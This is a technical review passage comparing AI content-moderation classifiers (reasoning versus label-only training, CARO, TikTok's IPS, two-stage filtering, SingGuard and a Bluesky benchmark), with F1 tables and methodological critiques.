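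In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of NVIDIA separated the effect of training a model on reasoning from the effect of having it write out its reasoning. They trained one version of Llama-3.1-8B on labels alone, one on reasoning, and one on a mixture, with a switch that turns the reasoning on or off. The table gives average F1 on standard safety tests and on policies the models had not seen in training.

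| Training | Reasoning when classifying | Standard tests | New policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Off | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Reasoning | On | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Mixture | Off | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Mixture | On | 0.846 | 0.868 |

The mixed model still beat the label-only model with reasoning turned off, so training on reasoning helped even when the model wrote none. Turning reasoning on added nothing on standard tests and 1.3 points on new policies. That gain came entirely from one of the two new-policy tests, where F1 rose from 0.832 to 0.865. The policies in that test can contradict ordinary safety rules, for instance by allowing slurs in a game. Written reasoning seems most useful when a policy conflicts with what the model learned in training.

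Few studies can separate the effect of training from the effect of reasoning at the time of the verdict. OpenAI compares trained reasoning models with untrained ones, and Meta's main experiments don't include a model trained with the same rewards to output only a label, so their gains could come from either or both.

### Reasoning from similar cases

Human moderators often settle a doubtful case by recalling how they decided similar ones. *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) trains a model to imitate this. For each training text, the researchers retrieved similar labelled texts and had DeepSeek R1 write reasoning that compared the new text with them. If the reasoning led to the wrong label, they asked R1 to reconsider. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on the results, then trained it further to prefer reasoning that draws analogies.

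The data are Chinese posts in six categories, some of them from real platforms. The scores are average F1.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | F1 |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 64.3 |
| Trained on labels only | 84.2 |
| Trained on ordinary reasoning | 80.0 |
| Ordinary reasoning plus reinforcement learning | 81.6 |
| CARO | 89.2 |

CARO's abstract reports a gain of 24.9 points over the untrained model, but training on labels alone provided 19.9 of them. CARO's advantage over label-only training is therefore 5 points, concentrated where the rules are vaguest. Ordinary reasoning did worse than labels alone. CARO's F1 for biased content was 81.2, compared with 70.7 for the label-only model, but the label-only model did slightly better on gambling and pornography.

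The last phase of CARO's training raised F1 by only 0.4 points but increased the share of outputs containing an analogy from 93.5% to 99.3%. Once trained, CARO writes the comparison cases itself instead of looking them up, so a moderator who reads "a similar post was judged harmless" can't assume that anyone judged such a post.

### Step-by-step supervision for short videos

TikTok's reviewers follow a decision tree. To decide whether a video is unoriginal, they first answer smaller questions, such as whether it carries someone else's watermark. The company normally discards these intermediate answers, but Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *IPS*, used them for training. Their prompt lists the smaller questions before the final one, and a small classifier predicts each answer from the model's internal state after that question. The model writes no reasoning, so it still reaches a verdict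 in a single pass.

The table compares F1 with that of the same 7-billion-parameter model trained only on final labels.

| Task | Final labels only | With the smaller questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unoriginal content | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 56.6 | 57.7 |
| Hateful memes (public data) | 70.9 | 72.6 |

These gains are modest and depend on which questions are asked. In one test with a smaller model, questions to which the answer was rarely "yes" lowered F1 from 48.6 to 47.1, while better-chosen questions raised it to 53.0. On a set of borderline sexual content, training with written chains of thought raised F1 from 45.3 to 46.7, the step-by-step method raised it to 46.8, and combining the two raised it to 47.7. The step-by-step method thus helped about as much as written reasoning, at a far lower cost per video.

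Liu and colleagues also ran the system on 10% of TikTok's traffic for 14 days. The rate at which users viewed inappropriate content fell by 0.22%. For sexually suggestive content, the reported fall was 0.3% in the results section and 1.3% in the ethics statement. The comparison was with an older, weaker model that had an F1 of 45.7 in the offline test. Replacing that model accounts for about 11 of the 12 points gained offline, and the smaller questions for about 1. The live test therefore shows that the new system worked better for users, but it doesn't show that the smaller questions were the reason.

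### A cheap filter first

Reasoning about every post is expensive. Majumdar and colleagues paid up to $49 to have Gemini 3.5 label 4,000 posts, or about $12,000 per million. OpenAI says that in some recent launches safety reasoning took as much as 16% of total computation. In areas such as biology and self-harm, the company first runs small, fast classifiers and sends only the content they pick out to Safety Reasoner. It sometimes runs the reasoning in the background while the user carries on.

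Engineers also call this a two-stage system. Unlike the first call of a two-stage prompt, the filter passes on only some of the posts and attaches no reasoning. In CARO, "two-stage" refers to two phases of training.

Suppose a million posts include 10,000 violations. A filter catches 95% of the violations and also passes on 5% of the acceptable posts, which leaves 59,000 posts to reason about. If the reasoning model then recognises 90% of the violations it receives, the system's recall is:

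0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

If reasoning takes 100 times as much compute as filtering, the system uses about 7% of the compute needed to reason about everything. The system's recall can't exceed the filter's 95%, however good the reasoning is, which is why OpenAI uses filters with high recall.

The acceptable posts that reach the second stage are also the ones that look most like violations. In *ToxiTwitch*, Ansari, Martin and Mashhadi (2026) used a small classifier to select chat comments from two channels on the streaming site Twitch. Annotators judged only 7.8% of the selected comments toxic on one channel and 23% on the other. Two small language models that reasoned step by step about these comments caught 81% to 90% of the toxic ones, but only 25% to 37% of the comments they flagged were toxic. Many comments relied on emotes, small pictures whose meaning is specific to a channel, and reasoning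 can't supply a meaning the model never learned. The study is small, but it shows that a reasoning stage doesn't necessarily remove the false positives that a crude filter lets through.

Newer models combine fast and reasoning-based classification in one system. Like gpt-oss-safeguard, *AdaGuard* (2026) and *SingGuard* (2026) take the policy as input with each request. SingGuard has a fast mode that gives a label and category directly, a slow mode that works through the policy rule by rule, and a hybrid mode that first labels the content "safe" or "unsafe" and reasons further only if its confidence is low. Because the first verdict can bias the later reasoning, SingGuard's developers train the two steps to depend less on each other. The hybrid mode also depends on reliable confidence estimates, and it will miss errors made with high confidence.

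### Company tests and an outside check

Company studies have advantages that academic benchmarks lack. TikTok trained its nudity classifier on 4 million examples and tested it on live traffic, and Meta's tasks come from decisions it has to make. But nobody outside the companies can rerun the tests or inspect the labels. Each company's reviewers labelled the content under its own policy, so a high score shows agreement with that company's judgement. The researchers also work for the firms that operate or release the systems, which gives them a reason to choose baselines that make those systems look better.

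Majumdar and colleagues published a test of the policy-in-the-prompt approach. They labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts under the platform's published definitions and compared several models with Bluesky's moderation system, which combines fixed thresholds on image scores with human moderators. These are the results on 1,000 random posts.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 with the full policy | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
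| Gemma 4 with the full policy | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.6 with the full policy | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Bluesky's system | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Bluesky's system missed most violations but raised no false alarms, while nearly half of Gemini's flags were wrong, so a platform that removes posts automatically might still prefer its own system. Only 2.7% of the random posts broke the rules, so every recall figure is based on fewer than 30 posts. The study also didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning, so it is stronger evidence for putting the policy in the prompt than for using a chain of thought.

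Specialised training could even worsen performance. Llama Guard 4, which Meta trained on a fixed list of harms, scored 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44 with Bluesky's policy.

Models also applied different rules from the same policy. Gemma 4 labeled a crude post about Christ intolerant because it targeted Christians, while Qwen 3.5 labeled it rude because of its language. When two of the researchers reviewed such disagreements and chose the better decision, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.27.
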